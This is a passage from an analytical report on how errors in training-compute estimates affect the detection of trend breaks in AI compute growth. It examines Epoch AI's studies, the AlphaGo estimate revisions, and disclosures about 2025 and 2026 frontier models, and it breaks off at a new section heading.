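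An error that grows or shrinks over time changes the fitted slope. If the logarithms of the estimates become too high by an extra g each year, the fitted slope is b + g, and adding more models with the same problem won't correct it. A constant error leaves the slope unchanged, but an error that starts growing partway through a series can create a false break. For example, if compute grows 5x per year throughout, but the ratio of estimated to true compute falls by 20% each year after some date, growth will appear to slow to 4x per year. After three years the estimates will be about half the true values, which is well within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for even its best-documented models.

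Medical statisticians have studied the same distinction. In *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy, in which the true effect was to raise hemoglobin by 6.9 grams per liter. Noisier blood measurements left the average estimated effect about right but raised the chance of missing the effect from 20% to 38%. The chance of finding an effect when there was none stayed at 5%.

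They then kept the extra noise but made the readings 5% too high in the iron group only, as might happen if clinics used a different kind of blood sample for those patients. The average estimated effect nearly doubled, to 13.3 grams per liter. If there were no real effect, the trial would still have found one 48% of the time.

To identify a trend break, analysts compare the models before a date with the models after it. If developers published the details of most of the earlier models and analysts had to impute those of most of the later ones, the two groups have different kinds of error. Disclosure seems to depend partly on time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 selected AI systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system from 2026.

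Cancer statistics show how an error that varies with time can distort a trend. American cancer registries publish their first count for a year about two years later, then keep adding missed cases and removing mistaken ones, so the newest years are the least complete. *Impact of Reporting Delay and Reporting Error on Cancer Incidence Rates* (Clegg, Feuer and colleagues, 2002) found that the published melanoma rate for white men seemed to level off or fall after 1996, with a best estimate of −4.2% per year. After correction for late reports, the rate rose by 4.1% per year from 1981 with no break. For melanoma in white patients, the correction to the newest year was only 14%, far smaller than the usual error in a compute estimate.

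The melanoma trend was easier to correct because the registries had years of records showing how their counts changed, and nobody has comparable records for closed models.

Some errors fall between these two types. They have no long-term direction, but neighboring points tend to be wrong in the same direction, as can happen when compute estimates share a source. Several high estimates in a row can then look like a new trend. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) discusses a similar problem in climate data, where a warm year tends to follow another warm year. After allowing for this, it finds that an apparent recent surge in the rate of global warming isn't statistically significant and would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

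### How a break search works

To search for a kink, an analyst fits a line whose slope can change at a date τ:

y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero before τ, and the slope after τ is b + d. The analyst tries many possible dates, finds the best-fitting line for each one, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. The US National Cancer Institute's software does this for trends in cancer rates, as Chen, Feuer and colleagues explain in *JOINPOINT*. They don't necessarily think cancer rates really change direction on a single date, but they find it a useful simplification. The same caution applies to compute, since the method will also assign a single break date to a gradual slowdown.

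The remaining question is whether the best kinked line is enough of an improvement over a straight one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then apart from a constant:

BIC = n × ln(SSE / n) + k × ln(n)

SSE is the sum of squared errors, and n and k are again the numbers of models and fitted parameters. Every possible kink date has the same penalty, so the date with the lowest BIC is simply the one with the smallest SSE. The penalty matters only in the comparison with the straight line. A kink adds two parameters, the change in slope and the date, so it must reduce SSE by more than this fraction to give a lower BIC:

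1 − n^(−2/n)

The required reduction is 37% with ten models, 17% with 40 and 3% with 400.

The next table applies this test to models spread evenly over ten years, with any change in slope halfway through. Even with perfect estimates, models would scatter around the trend because developers make different choices, and the table assumes this scatter has a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The reductions are approximate, and results from any one sample would vary.

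| Situation | Models | Reduction in SSE | Required reduction | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real slowdown from 6.9x to 4.2x, accurate estimates | 40 | 22% | 17% | Real break found |
| Same slowdown, with random errors of 0.4 orders of magnitude | 40 | 9% | 17% | Real break missed |
| Same slowdown and random errors | 400 | 9% | 3% | Real break found |
| Steady 5x growth, with later estimates falling 20% further behind each year | 40 | 5% | 17% | No break found |
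| Same steady growth and time-linked error | 400 | 5% | 3% | False break found |

Random errors raise the SSE of both lines, so the kink accounts for a smaller share of the total and is easier to miss. More data can fix this, but it makes a time-linked error worse, because that error puts a kink in the estimates themselves and a larger sample makes it clearer. BIC cannot distinguish a change in compute from a change in how well analysts estimate it. A sample of 400 is plausible for a study of notable models in general, since Epoch AI's 2024 analysis had 333 compute estimates. Frontier samples are much smaller, so they offer less protection against random errors.

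Searching many dates also increases the chance of finding a break in pure noise. An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst chose the date in advance. According to Muggeo, ordinary tests produce false positives about three to five times as often as they should, so a test with a nominal 5% error rate would detect a break in about 15% to 25% of series that have none.

One solution is to repeat the whole search on artificial data that has no break. The National Cancer Institute's software can shuffle the errors around the fitted line thousands of times, search each shuffled series, and count how often chance produces an equally large improvement in fit. But this test doesn't always agree with BIC. *Guidance for Selecting Model Options in the National Cancer Institute Joinpoint Regression Software* (Irimata, Bastian and colleagues, 2022) applied both to 11 years of data on how often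 American doctors recorded children's height and weight at checkups. BIC gave a break in 2008, while the shuffling test gave none.

An estimate of the growth rate after a break should also account for uncertainty in the break's date. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models use computing power when designing research experiments, compared with human experts. They found that progress sped up in December 2025, after which the measure doubled every 3.0 months. When they resampled their test results and chose a new break date each time, the 95% interval for this doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months. Keeping the December date fixed would have narrowed it to 2.3 to 4.8 months. The break fell on that date in only 48% of the resamples, though in most of the others it fell on the release date of a nearby model.

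### Why searches miss the newest breaks

A search for trend breaks needs a minimum number of models on each side of a break. Otherwise, the fitted line could change slope at the second-to-last model and pass exactly through the last one, so a single wrong estimate could create a new trend.

The minimum number of data points required on each side of a break varies. Epoch AI required ten models on each side in its 2024 study, Jaffe and Sherburn required three, and the National Cancer Institute's default is also three points in the first and last segments. A high minimum gives more reliable slopes but rules out recent dates. Under Epoch AI's rule, a search can't detect a break until about a year after it happens if ten frontier models come out each year, or about two years if only five do. The delay is longer if some of the new models have no compute estimates, because those models don't count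 toward the minimum.

Even ten models may be too few if they all come out within a few months. Epoch AI had rejected a kink in its data on notable models based on BIC. When it resampled the data, the 90% interval for the kink's date extended to October 2023, about seven months before the data ended. The interval for growth after the kink ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x per year. The upper figure probably comes from resamples with very late kinks, where a few months of scattered points determined the slope.

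Lowering the minimum doesn't necessarily reveal a recent change. Irimata and colleagues studied homicide deaths among Americans aged 10 to 24 from 2000 to 2017. The rate seemed to turn downward after 2016, but the default settings allowed no break later than 2015. When they changed the settings to allow a break in 2016, the software still didn't detect one. A separate test showed a significant difference between 2016 and 2017, but the fall was only 5% and could have been an ordinary one-year fluctuation.

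Compute trends have the same problem because a change in growth takes time to become larger than the errors in the estimates. If growth slows from 6.9x to 4.2x per year, a model released a year later will have about 1.6 times less compute than the old trend predicts. The difference takes 2.2 years to reach a factor of three. Until then, a single new model far below the old line could reflect either a slowdown or an estimate that is too low.

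## Which published breaks depend on a few data points?

The best-studied trend break in training compute is a slowdown among frontier models around 2018. Epoch AI's data support a break at about that time however the analysis is set up, but estimated growth afterward ranges from 3.3x to 4.8x per year, depending on whether the sample includes two game-playing systems and what kind of break the analyst allows. Several other published results depend on even fewer models.

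### The 2018 slowdown

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used 333 compute estimates for notable models released from 2010 to May 2024, more than three times as many as its 2022 study. It compared four kinds of trend: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, a line with a kink, a line with a jump after which the slope could also change, and a hyperbolic curve, on which growth keeps accelerating. It then ran the BIC search described earlier for kinks and jumps, and repeated every fit on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

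It also used cross-validation, which tests how well a fitted line predicts models left out of the fit. The analyst splits the models into ten groups, fits the line to nine of them, measures the squared error on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been left out once.

The main frontier result leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. Epoch AI considered them poor examples of modern machine learning because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. It also published results that include them.

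| Sample | Type of break | BIC | Break date | Interval for the date | Growth afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two AlphaGo systems | Kink | 201.5 | January 2018 | October 2016 to August 2019 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Without the two AlphaGo systems | Jump | 203.2 | August 2018 | September 2014 to June 2020 | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |
| With them | Kink | 201.4 | January 2018 | December 2016 to January 2018 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
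| With them | Jump | 195.1 | June 2018 | December 2016 to April 2019 | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |

The existence of a break doesn't depend on the two AlphaGo systems. Both kinds of break had better BIC scores than the straight line in every bootstrap sample. The straight line scored 222.4 without the two systems and 239.3 with them, but these scores can't be compared with each other because they come from different samples.

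The estimated growth rate after the break depends on a few data points. In its text, Epoch AI reports that the best fit with AlphaGo included is a slowdown to 3.3x per year. But in its table, the jump model has a BIC six points lower than the kink model, which indicates a better fit, and growth after the jump is 4.4x per year. To get 3.3x, an analyst has to include the two AlphaGo systems and force the two trend lines to meet.

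Adding AlphaGo narrows the interval for the kink's date from almost three years to 13 months, probably because two extreme points in 2017 place the kink near that year in nearly every resample. The narrower interval doesn't necessarily make the date more reliable. Epoch AI also labels the intervals inconsistently, calling the one from October 2016 to August 2019 an 80% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the table. If 80% is right, a 90% interval would be roughly a quarter wider.

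Cross-validation gives weaker support for the break than BIC does. Without AlphaGo, the average squared error on left-out models was 0.53 for the straight line, 0.51 for the kink and 0.54 for the jump. The kink fits the data much better than the straight line but predicts left-out models only slightly better.

### Removing AlphaGo and revising it

Leaving a model out tests whether the result depends on including it, but not how the result would change if the model's compute estimate were wrong. A model with a revised estimate stays in the sample with a different compute value. The difference between leaving a model out and revising its estimate is large for the AlphaGo systems, because Epoch AI has since changed both estimates.

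In April 2024, Epoch AI described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained on more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. In a later edition of its data, which runs to September 2025, Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰. Both figures are less than a hundredth of the earlier estimates, and its documentation changelog has no entry for the revision.

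A change in what Epoch AI counts could explain it. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute to generate its self-play games than to learn from them, so counting only the training updates would sharply lower its compute total.

With the later figures, neither system is an outlier. Among the notable models in that edition, AlphaGo Zero ranks fifth by training compute at its release and AlphaGo Master ranks tenth, so both still qualify as frontier models. A new fit using these figures would probably be similar to the one that excluded both systems.

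These two estimates have been distorting trends since 2018. OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published that year, used 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero's high value made that trend steeper because it came near the end of the series, but it made trends measured three years later flatter because it was then near the start of the period.

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, compared the largest training runs and found that compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Lyzhov called this a severe slowdown. In this comparison, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 2.6 years earlier, so compute grew by only 1.2x per year.

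Most of the apparent stall came from one estimate. In the later figures, the largest model when AlphaGo Zero came out was GNMT, Google's translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 47 times as much, so the record grew 4.4x per year over the same 2.6 years.

### Two earlier studies

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) also includes AlphaGo. It covers 123 systems and describes two changes. Growth in training compute sped up around 2010, and in late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with an early version of AlphaGo. These models used about 100 times as much compute as ordinary models of the time.

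The large models were separated from the rest by eye, and a statistical threshold was then chosen to reproduce that split. Moving the threshold made little difference to the doubling time for large models from 2016 to 2022, which stayed between 10.3 and 11.6 months as the group grew from 20 models to 32.

The analysis of record-setting models was more sensitive to individual data points. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, there were seven records from 2016 to 2022, and the 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.3 to 1.6 orders of magnitude per year, or roughly 2x to 40x. Without those two systems, the interval narrowed to 0.3 to 0.6, and the number of records rose to nine because later models that had used less compute than they did then counted as records.

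The date of the late-2015 jump also depends on a few models. Sevilla and colleagues saw a jump in record training compute around September 2015. In the later edition of Epoch AI's data, the record rises almost 90-fold in the second half of 2014, ending with the language model SNM-skip at 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The early AlphaGo version of October 2015 used only about a quarter more compute than SNM-skip. Anyone looking for a jump in the later data would probably date it a year earlier.

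Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, found a slowdown by fitting a kinked line to models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. BIC favored the kinked line over a straight one by 32 points, far more than analysts usually require for strong evidence. Using another criterion, Lohn estimated a one-in-fifty-million chance that the straight line was better. Both results assume that the compute estimates are correct, and a large error in the estimate for one record holder could change which models are in the sample.

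If the sample had included AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the value implied by Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3, a later model would have needed 2 × 10²² FLOP to qualify. In the later edition of Epoch AI's data, no notable model reached that level until September 2019. With AlphaGo Zero at its revised value, four models would have qualified before then, including GPT-2 and Facebook's RoBERTa. The original estimate would therefore have added a very high point in 2017 and removed the lower points that followed it.

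Lohn cited the widening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, about 250, 500 and 1,000 days, as evidence of the slowdown. Those are only three data points, and a longer gap doesn't imply slower compute growth if the next model is large enough.

### Growth rates that held

Long-run average growth rates have been much more stable than break dates. They fall between 5.15x and 5.44x per year for every definition of the frontier from the top 5 to the top 20. In each of those samples, a trend with a jump also fit better than a straight line in every resample.

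These sixteen definitions overlap, because every model in the top 5 is also in the top 20. A wrong estimate for one of the largest models would therefore affect all of them. The definitions also seem to include the AlphaGo systems, since the jump's BIC advantage for the top ten is 39.6 here, close to the 44.2 that Epoch AI reported with AlphaGo and far from the 19.2 without it. The agreement among the definitions is good evidence that the cutoff doesn't matter, but it can't rule out errors in the compute estimates.

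The rate since 2018 has also held up. In a separate study of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI found that compute grew 4.2x per year, with the middle 80% of its resamples between 3.7x and 4.6x. The result was similar for the top 5, 10 and 15 models, and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. Multiplying the separate trends in chip speed, number of chips and training time gave 4.3x, which is a useful consistency check, although many compute estimates are calculated from the same three inputs.

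For notable models in general, the estimated growth rate was 4.4x per year in 2022, based on 98 models, and 4.1x in 2024, based on 333. A table accompanying the later edition gives 4.7x, based on 428. The estimates differ by less than a fifth, although the number of models more than quadrupled.

Among language models, the growth rate again seems more certain than the break. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that growth in the training compute of the ten largest models slowed in June 2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth after that was 5.0x per year (3.1x to 7.3x), and Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models since 2020 is also about 5x (4x to 6x). But the BIC scores for a kink and a jump differed by only 0.6 in the 2024 analysis, which is hardly enough to distinguish them. The jump scored slightly better and gave growth of 6.7x per year afterward.

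### Short series

Epoch AI's growth rate of 10.9x per year (4.0x to 62.6x) for OpenAI's flagship GPT models comes from only five points. If those are GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the later edition of the data gives 11.8x. Tripling the compute estimate for GPT-4 would raise that rate to 13.5x. Dropping GPT-1, a small research model from 2018 whose compute is well documented, would have a larger effect, lowering the rate from 11.8x to 6.8x.

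Epoch AI preferred to use all of OpenAI's top models, which gives 5.3x, with an interval from 2.5x to 10.2x. It also noted that a trend that slows over time would fit the five GPT models better.

Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4x per year from February 2022 to May 2024. This matches the long-run rate, but the uncertainty interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x, so growth could also have slowed or accelerated sharply.

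Errors in compute estimates are probably not the main cause. Judging by the cross-validation error, notable models typically fall about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 60, from the trend line. These models range from small academic projects to GPT-4, so a slope fitted over little more than two years depends heavily on which ones are in the sample.

Epoch AI also tested whether Google had begun to scale up faster with Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time, and the result was inconclusive. Both kinds of break had a much better BIC than a straight line, by 26 points for a kink and 34 for a jump. But the straight line did better in cross-validation, with an average squared error of 1.37, compared with 1.42 for the kink and 1.50 for the jump. The growth rate afterward was 3.5x with a kink and 5.2x with a jump, compared with 4.9x for the straight line, so whether growth slowed depends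 on which kind of break is fitted. Epoch AI kept the straight line.

Both fits put the break in January 2018. The search could not have found an acceleration at Gemini Ultra, because it required ten models after any break. Gemini Ultra came out in December 2023, five months before the data ended, and Google released fewer than ten of its top models in that time.

### China and the rest of the world

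In January 2025, Epoch AI compared language models developed in China with those developed elsewhere. It first excluded the two AlphaGo systems, then took the ten largest models at any time in each group and kept the language and multimodal models released since 2018. That left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

The data initially lacked compute estimates for several leading closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI imputed 11 values from benchmark scores and reported that adding them did not noticeably change the main results.

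Epoch AI's rules for choosing a line mattered more. By default, it chose the fit with the lowest BIC. If the scores were within two points of each other, it chose the fit with the lower cross-validation error, and if those errors were within 5%, it chose the simplest fit. Outside China, these rules selected a single straight line with growth of 4.8x per year. Using BIC alone, Epoch AI would have chosen a break in December 2019, with growth of 4.3x per year afterward.

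The minimum segment length had a similar effect. Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of a break and called the number "somewhat arbitrary". With a minimum of five, the preferred fit again had a break in late 2019, followed by growth of 4.4x. So the same compute estimates can show either steady growth or a slowdown in late 2019, depending on these settings.

The Chinese series had a break under either rule, but its date and type changed. The full procedure gave a kink in October 2021, followed by growth of 2.9x per year. BIC alone gave a jump in April 2021, followed by growth of 3.5x per year. Chinese models would need about two years at 2.9x to reach the level of the non-Chinese trend at the time, or a year and a half at 3.5x.

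The test with the 11 imputed models only compares the trend that includes them at their imputed values with the trend that excludes them. It doesn't show how the trend would change if the imputed values shared an error. As a rough illustration, suppose the 60 non-Chinese models were spread evenly from 2018 to 2024 and the 11 imputed ones were the newest. If all 11 estimates were twice the true values, correcting them would lower the growth rate from 4.8x to 4.4x. This change is almost as large as the effect of choosing a line by BIC alone.

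### What the bootstraps left out

Only Sevilla and colleagues describe varying the compute values. They multiplied every estimate by a random factor between one half and two in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples. Epoch AI describes resampling the models for its 2024 analysis, its study of growth since 2018 and its comparison with China, but does not mention varying their compute values. Lohn reports no bootstrap. Alongside the later edition of its data, Epoch AI writes, "We assume our estimates are unbiased".

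Sevilla and colleagues used a narrow range. They chose a factor of two because it matched the differences between two estimation methods on a few papers. A random factor spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one half and two has a standard deviation of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.30 for the best confidence grade that Epoch AI uses now. A factor of two was more reasonable in 2022 than it would be for recent closed models, because most of the large models in the sample had published details.

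Redrawing the estimates this way would probably not have changed the later results much. Frontier models typically fall about 0.7 orders of magnitude from Epoch AI's straight line, so adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.17 would widen the interval for the slope by only about 3%. Independent errors are already part of the scatter around the line. Resampling the models therefore captures much of their effect, and adding more noise partly counts them twice.

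Errors that are shared across compute estimates or that change over time are a bigger problem, and none of these studies accounts for them. Resampling the models or varying each estimate separately will not reveal these errors.

### Estimate error against modelling choices

The table compares how the two sources of uncertainty affect the estimate of frontier growth since 2018, using 4.2x per year as the baseline. The first two changes come from Epoch AI's results. The others are rough calculations that assume 60 frontier models spread evenly from January 2018 to May 2024.

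| Change | Growth since 2018 |
|---|---|
| Allow a jump instead of a kink | 4.8x |
| Include the AlphaGo systems at their old values, with a kink | 3.3x |
| Triple the estimate for GPT-4 | 4.2x |
| Let estimates drift upward, reaching twice the true value by May 2024 | 4.7x |
| Let them drift upward to three times the true value | 5.0x |

Revising the compute estimate for a single closed model hardly matters in a sample this large. A revision to GPT-4's estimate can reverse the apparent change in growth in a series of three record holders, but here GPT-4 is one of 60 models. The AlphaGo systems had more influence because they were close to the break and much more than a factor of three above the trend.

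Drift can matter as much as the choice between a kink and a jump, but only if it affects most of the sample. That seems unlikely for the 2018 break. Developers published enough detail to estimate training compute for most of the large models released from 2018 to 2022, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and the 2024 analysis came before Epoch AI added the 11 imputed values. Modelling choices are probably a larger source of uncertainty than drift for growth rates over this period.

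Including AlphaGo leaves the kink in January 2018, and switching to a jump moves the break by five to seven months. The break date is more sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. In the earlier example of a slowdown from 6.9x to 4.2x, doubling every estimate after the break moved it by 1.4 years. That shift is about half the width of the interval Epoch AI got by resampling the models, so better compute estimates alone would not date the slowdown precisely.

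## Has growth slowed since GPT-4, or have the largest runs gone unrecorded?

Since GPT-4, training compute has grown slowly for the best models and much faster for the largest training runs, at least until early 2025. It is harder to tell whether growth in the largest runs has slowed since then, because outsiders have almost no compute estimates for the closed models of 2026. The informal figures for that year suggest a slowdown, but one was revised down by a factor of four.

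### GPT-5 and the case for a slowdown

Earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Another step of that size would have put GPT-5 at around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The central estimate is about three times GPT-4's compute, and the range runs from slightly less than GPT-4's to nearly ten times as much.

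Epoch AI's judgment that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. The estimate based on benchmark scores is almost the same as the estimate for GPT-5, while the range based on hardware is mostly above GPT-5's. Using the hardware range, the chance that GPT-5 used less compute is roughly nine in ten, if we assume that GPT-5's range is a 90% interval, GPT-4.5's is an 80% interval, and the errors are independent.

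In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model partly because it could not quickly post-train one the size of GPT-4.5. The new methods needed many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a large model, and high-quality training tasks, which take time to design. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding.

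Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute catches up after eight months. Total compute only doubles in that time, so models can improve quickly with little change on a compute chart. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by more than five in four months. Epoch AI therefore expected this phase to last not much more than a year, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It also acknowledged that shortages of training data or tasks could hold growth back for longer.

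Chips were another limit. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. He also thought a hundredfold increase every two years was unrealistic, because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. Over three years, the same increase requires capacity to grow a little under fivefold each year. He did not expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

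### Why the largest runs still showed 5x growth

Epoch AI's growth rate of 5x per year describes the largest models, which were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform its rivals on benchmarks. Most of the best models did not exceed three times GPT-4's compute.

The recent part of the 5x trend depends heavily on xAI. The table shows how fast the largest run has grown since GPT-4's release on March 14, 2023, for different choices of endpoint model.

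| Endpoint | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025), from benchmarks | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.8x per year |
| GPT-4.5, from hardware | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.4x |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.0x |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.9x |

Without xAI's models, growth in the two years after GPT-4 was well below the 5x trend on either estimate for GPT-4.5. Including Grok 3 puts growth right on the trend, but growth measured to Grok 4, five months later, was already below it.

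The estimate for Grok 4 may be out of date. Epoch AI's notes assume that xAI gave Grok 4 the same pretraining as Grok 3, and that reinforcement learning added between 10% and 100% as much compute again. They also assume that Grok 3 had a tenth as much reinforcement learning. The estimate is the geometric mean of the low and high cases. With the current figure of 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, those cases are:

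low: 1.1 × 4.6 × 10²⁶ / 1.01 = 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

high: 2 × 4.6 × 10²⁶ / 1.1 = 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Their geometric mean is 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the database lists 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI may have used an earlier, lower figure for Grok 3. At 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 would be 4.4x per year, so this inconsistency accounts for about half of the apparent shortfall from 5x.

### The missing closed models

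The slowdown could also come from gaps in the data. Costa's audit found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems but none for most closed systems. Disclosure depends on the developer, the type of access and the date, so Costa warns against treating the missing values as random.

The contrast between closed and open-weight systems may be exaggerated. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records needed to compare compute with capability, which could explain why every open-weight system had a compute estimate. The audit also took most of its compute values from Epoch AI and from Our World in Data's processed version of the same data. It is therefore useful for checking what Epoch AI's database contained in August 2026, but it provides no independent evidence of how much compute the missing models used.

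Missing models can flatten a trend. Suppose developers release one closed model and one open-weight model every six months, eight of each in total. Compute grows 5x per year for both kinds, and each closed model uses ten times as much as the open-weight model released alongside it. With complete data, the fitted growth rate is 5x per year. Without estimates for the last three closed models, the fitted rate falls to 3.5x. Growth in the largest recorded run looks even slower. The last open-weight model uses only 12% more compute than the last recorded closed model, released 18 months earlier, although the largest run grew elevenfold over that period.

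The list of record holders also seems to be missing recent runs. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July and September 2026. If it was still the largest in September, the compute of the largest run had grown 2.5x per year since GPT-4, compared with 3.9x per year between GPT-4 and Grok 4's release. The whole difference comes from the 14 months without a new entry. The 2026 edition of the data includes newer open-weight models, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, so it didn't set a new record.

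Epoch AI fits its growth rate of 5x per year only to models that have compute estimates. If the large closed models of 2026 have none, the fit effectively ends in 2025. The rate can then stay at 5x even if growth slowed in 2026, so a stable rate is weak evidence that growth continued.

A gap in the data can hide growth only if the missing models are larger than the recorded ones. If most of them are ordinary in size, adding them would lower the trend.

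Compute estimates for open-weight models may also become harder to make. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared successive releases in ten families of open models using 24 indicators of pretraining disclosure. On the four indicators about compute, later releases lost credit ten times and gained it six times. Only two of the 41 releases fully met the requirement for reporting the compute of the final training run. Analysts can usually still estimate compute by counting operations, since 37 of the 41 met the requirement for data size, but this would stop working if developers withheld token counts as well. DeepSeek's overall score fell from 6 to 3 out of 24 over its last few releases.

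### A guess for Claude Mythos 5

With no official figures for the largest models of 2026, some outsiders have made their own estimates. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain. Nesov assumed that each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and used about 300 megawatts of it for pretraining, enough to power around 200,000 H100s. With three months of training in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

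200,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Nesov then calculated that this compute could efficiently train a model of about 10 trillion parameters, which would fit in the memory of the server racks available in 2026. That fit shows only that Anthropic could have run such a model for its customers. It is not separate evidence of the training compute, because Nesov calculated the model's size from that compute.

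xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and Mythos 5 followed about a year later. A rise from 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is a factor of 2.6, or about half of what a trend of 5x per year predicts. Doubling the figure for Mythos 5, or halving the one for Grok 4, would restore the trend. If both estimates have the error of Epoch AI's best confidence grade, a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 13.

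The comparison has other weaknesses. Nesov's figure covers only pretraining, whereas Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 includes reinforcement learning. The growth rate also depends on the exact gap between the releases. If the gap were nine months, the same factor of 2.6 would mean growth of 3.6x per year.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In a rare official disclosure on December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The models below that threshold include some that advanced the frontier of ability. McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute, and he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

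Outsiders had been assuming much larger numbers. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticized a proposed regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

The disclosure supports a slowdown among the best models. A Claude model released in mid-2026, 3.3 years after GPT-4, and trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would have used less than five times GPT-4's compute. That is growth of at most 1.6x per year, the same rate as a tripling over the two and a half years to September 2025. The conclusion holds across the 90% interval of the GPT-4 estimate, which puts the upper limit on growth between 1.3x and 2.1x per year, far below 5x.

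Anthropic's disclosure is much less informative about the largest runs, because "most" leaves room for exceptions. Replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure, Nesov pointed out that Mythos 5, the related Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 could all be above 10²⁶. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its statement includes post-training, so the total can't leave out a large amount of reinforcement learning.

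Nesov still revised several estimates, because the disclosure probably did cover some of Anthropic's Opus models. Nesov had put the first pretraining run for the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, the output of about 50,000 H100s. The new guess is 16-bit arithmetic and the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. With three months at 40% utilisation, that comes to:

25,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

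Each of the two changes halves the estimate. If Nesov is right about which models Anthropic meant, the old guess was at least three times too high. Outsiders can rarely check a hardware-based estimate for a closed model, so even this indirect test is useful.

The other two estimates also fell to about a quarter of their earlier values, because all three shared the same assumptions about number format and hardware. Nesov now uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0, compared with the earlier 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Mythos 5. The expected pretraining compute for a large 2027 model fell from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷. Since the estimates fell by similar factors, the growth from one of Nesov's models to the next has hardly changed. Measured from Grok 4, however, the estimated growth has become a decline, because 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is only 60% of Grok 4's estimated compute. If Fable 5.0 and Mythos 5 are that size,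 neither was a record.

### Have the largest runs slowed?

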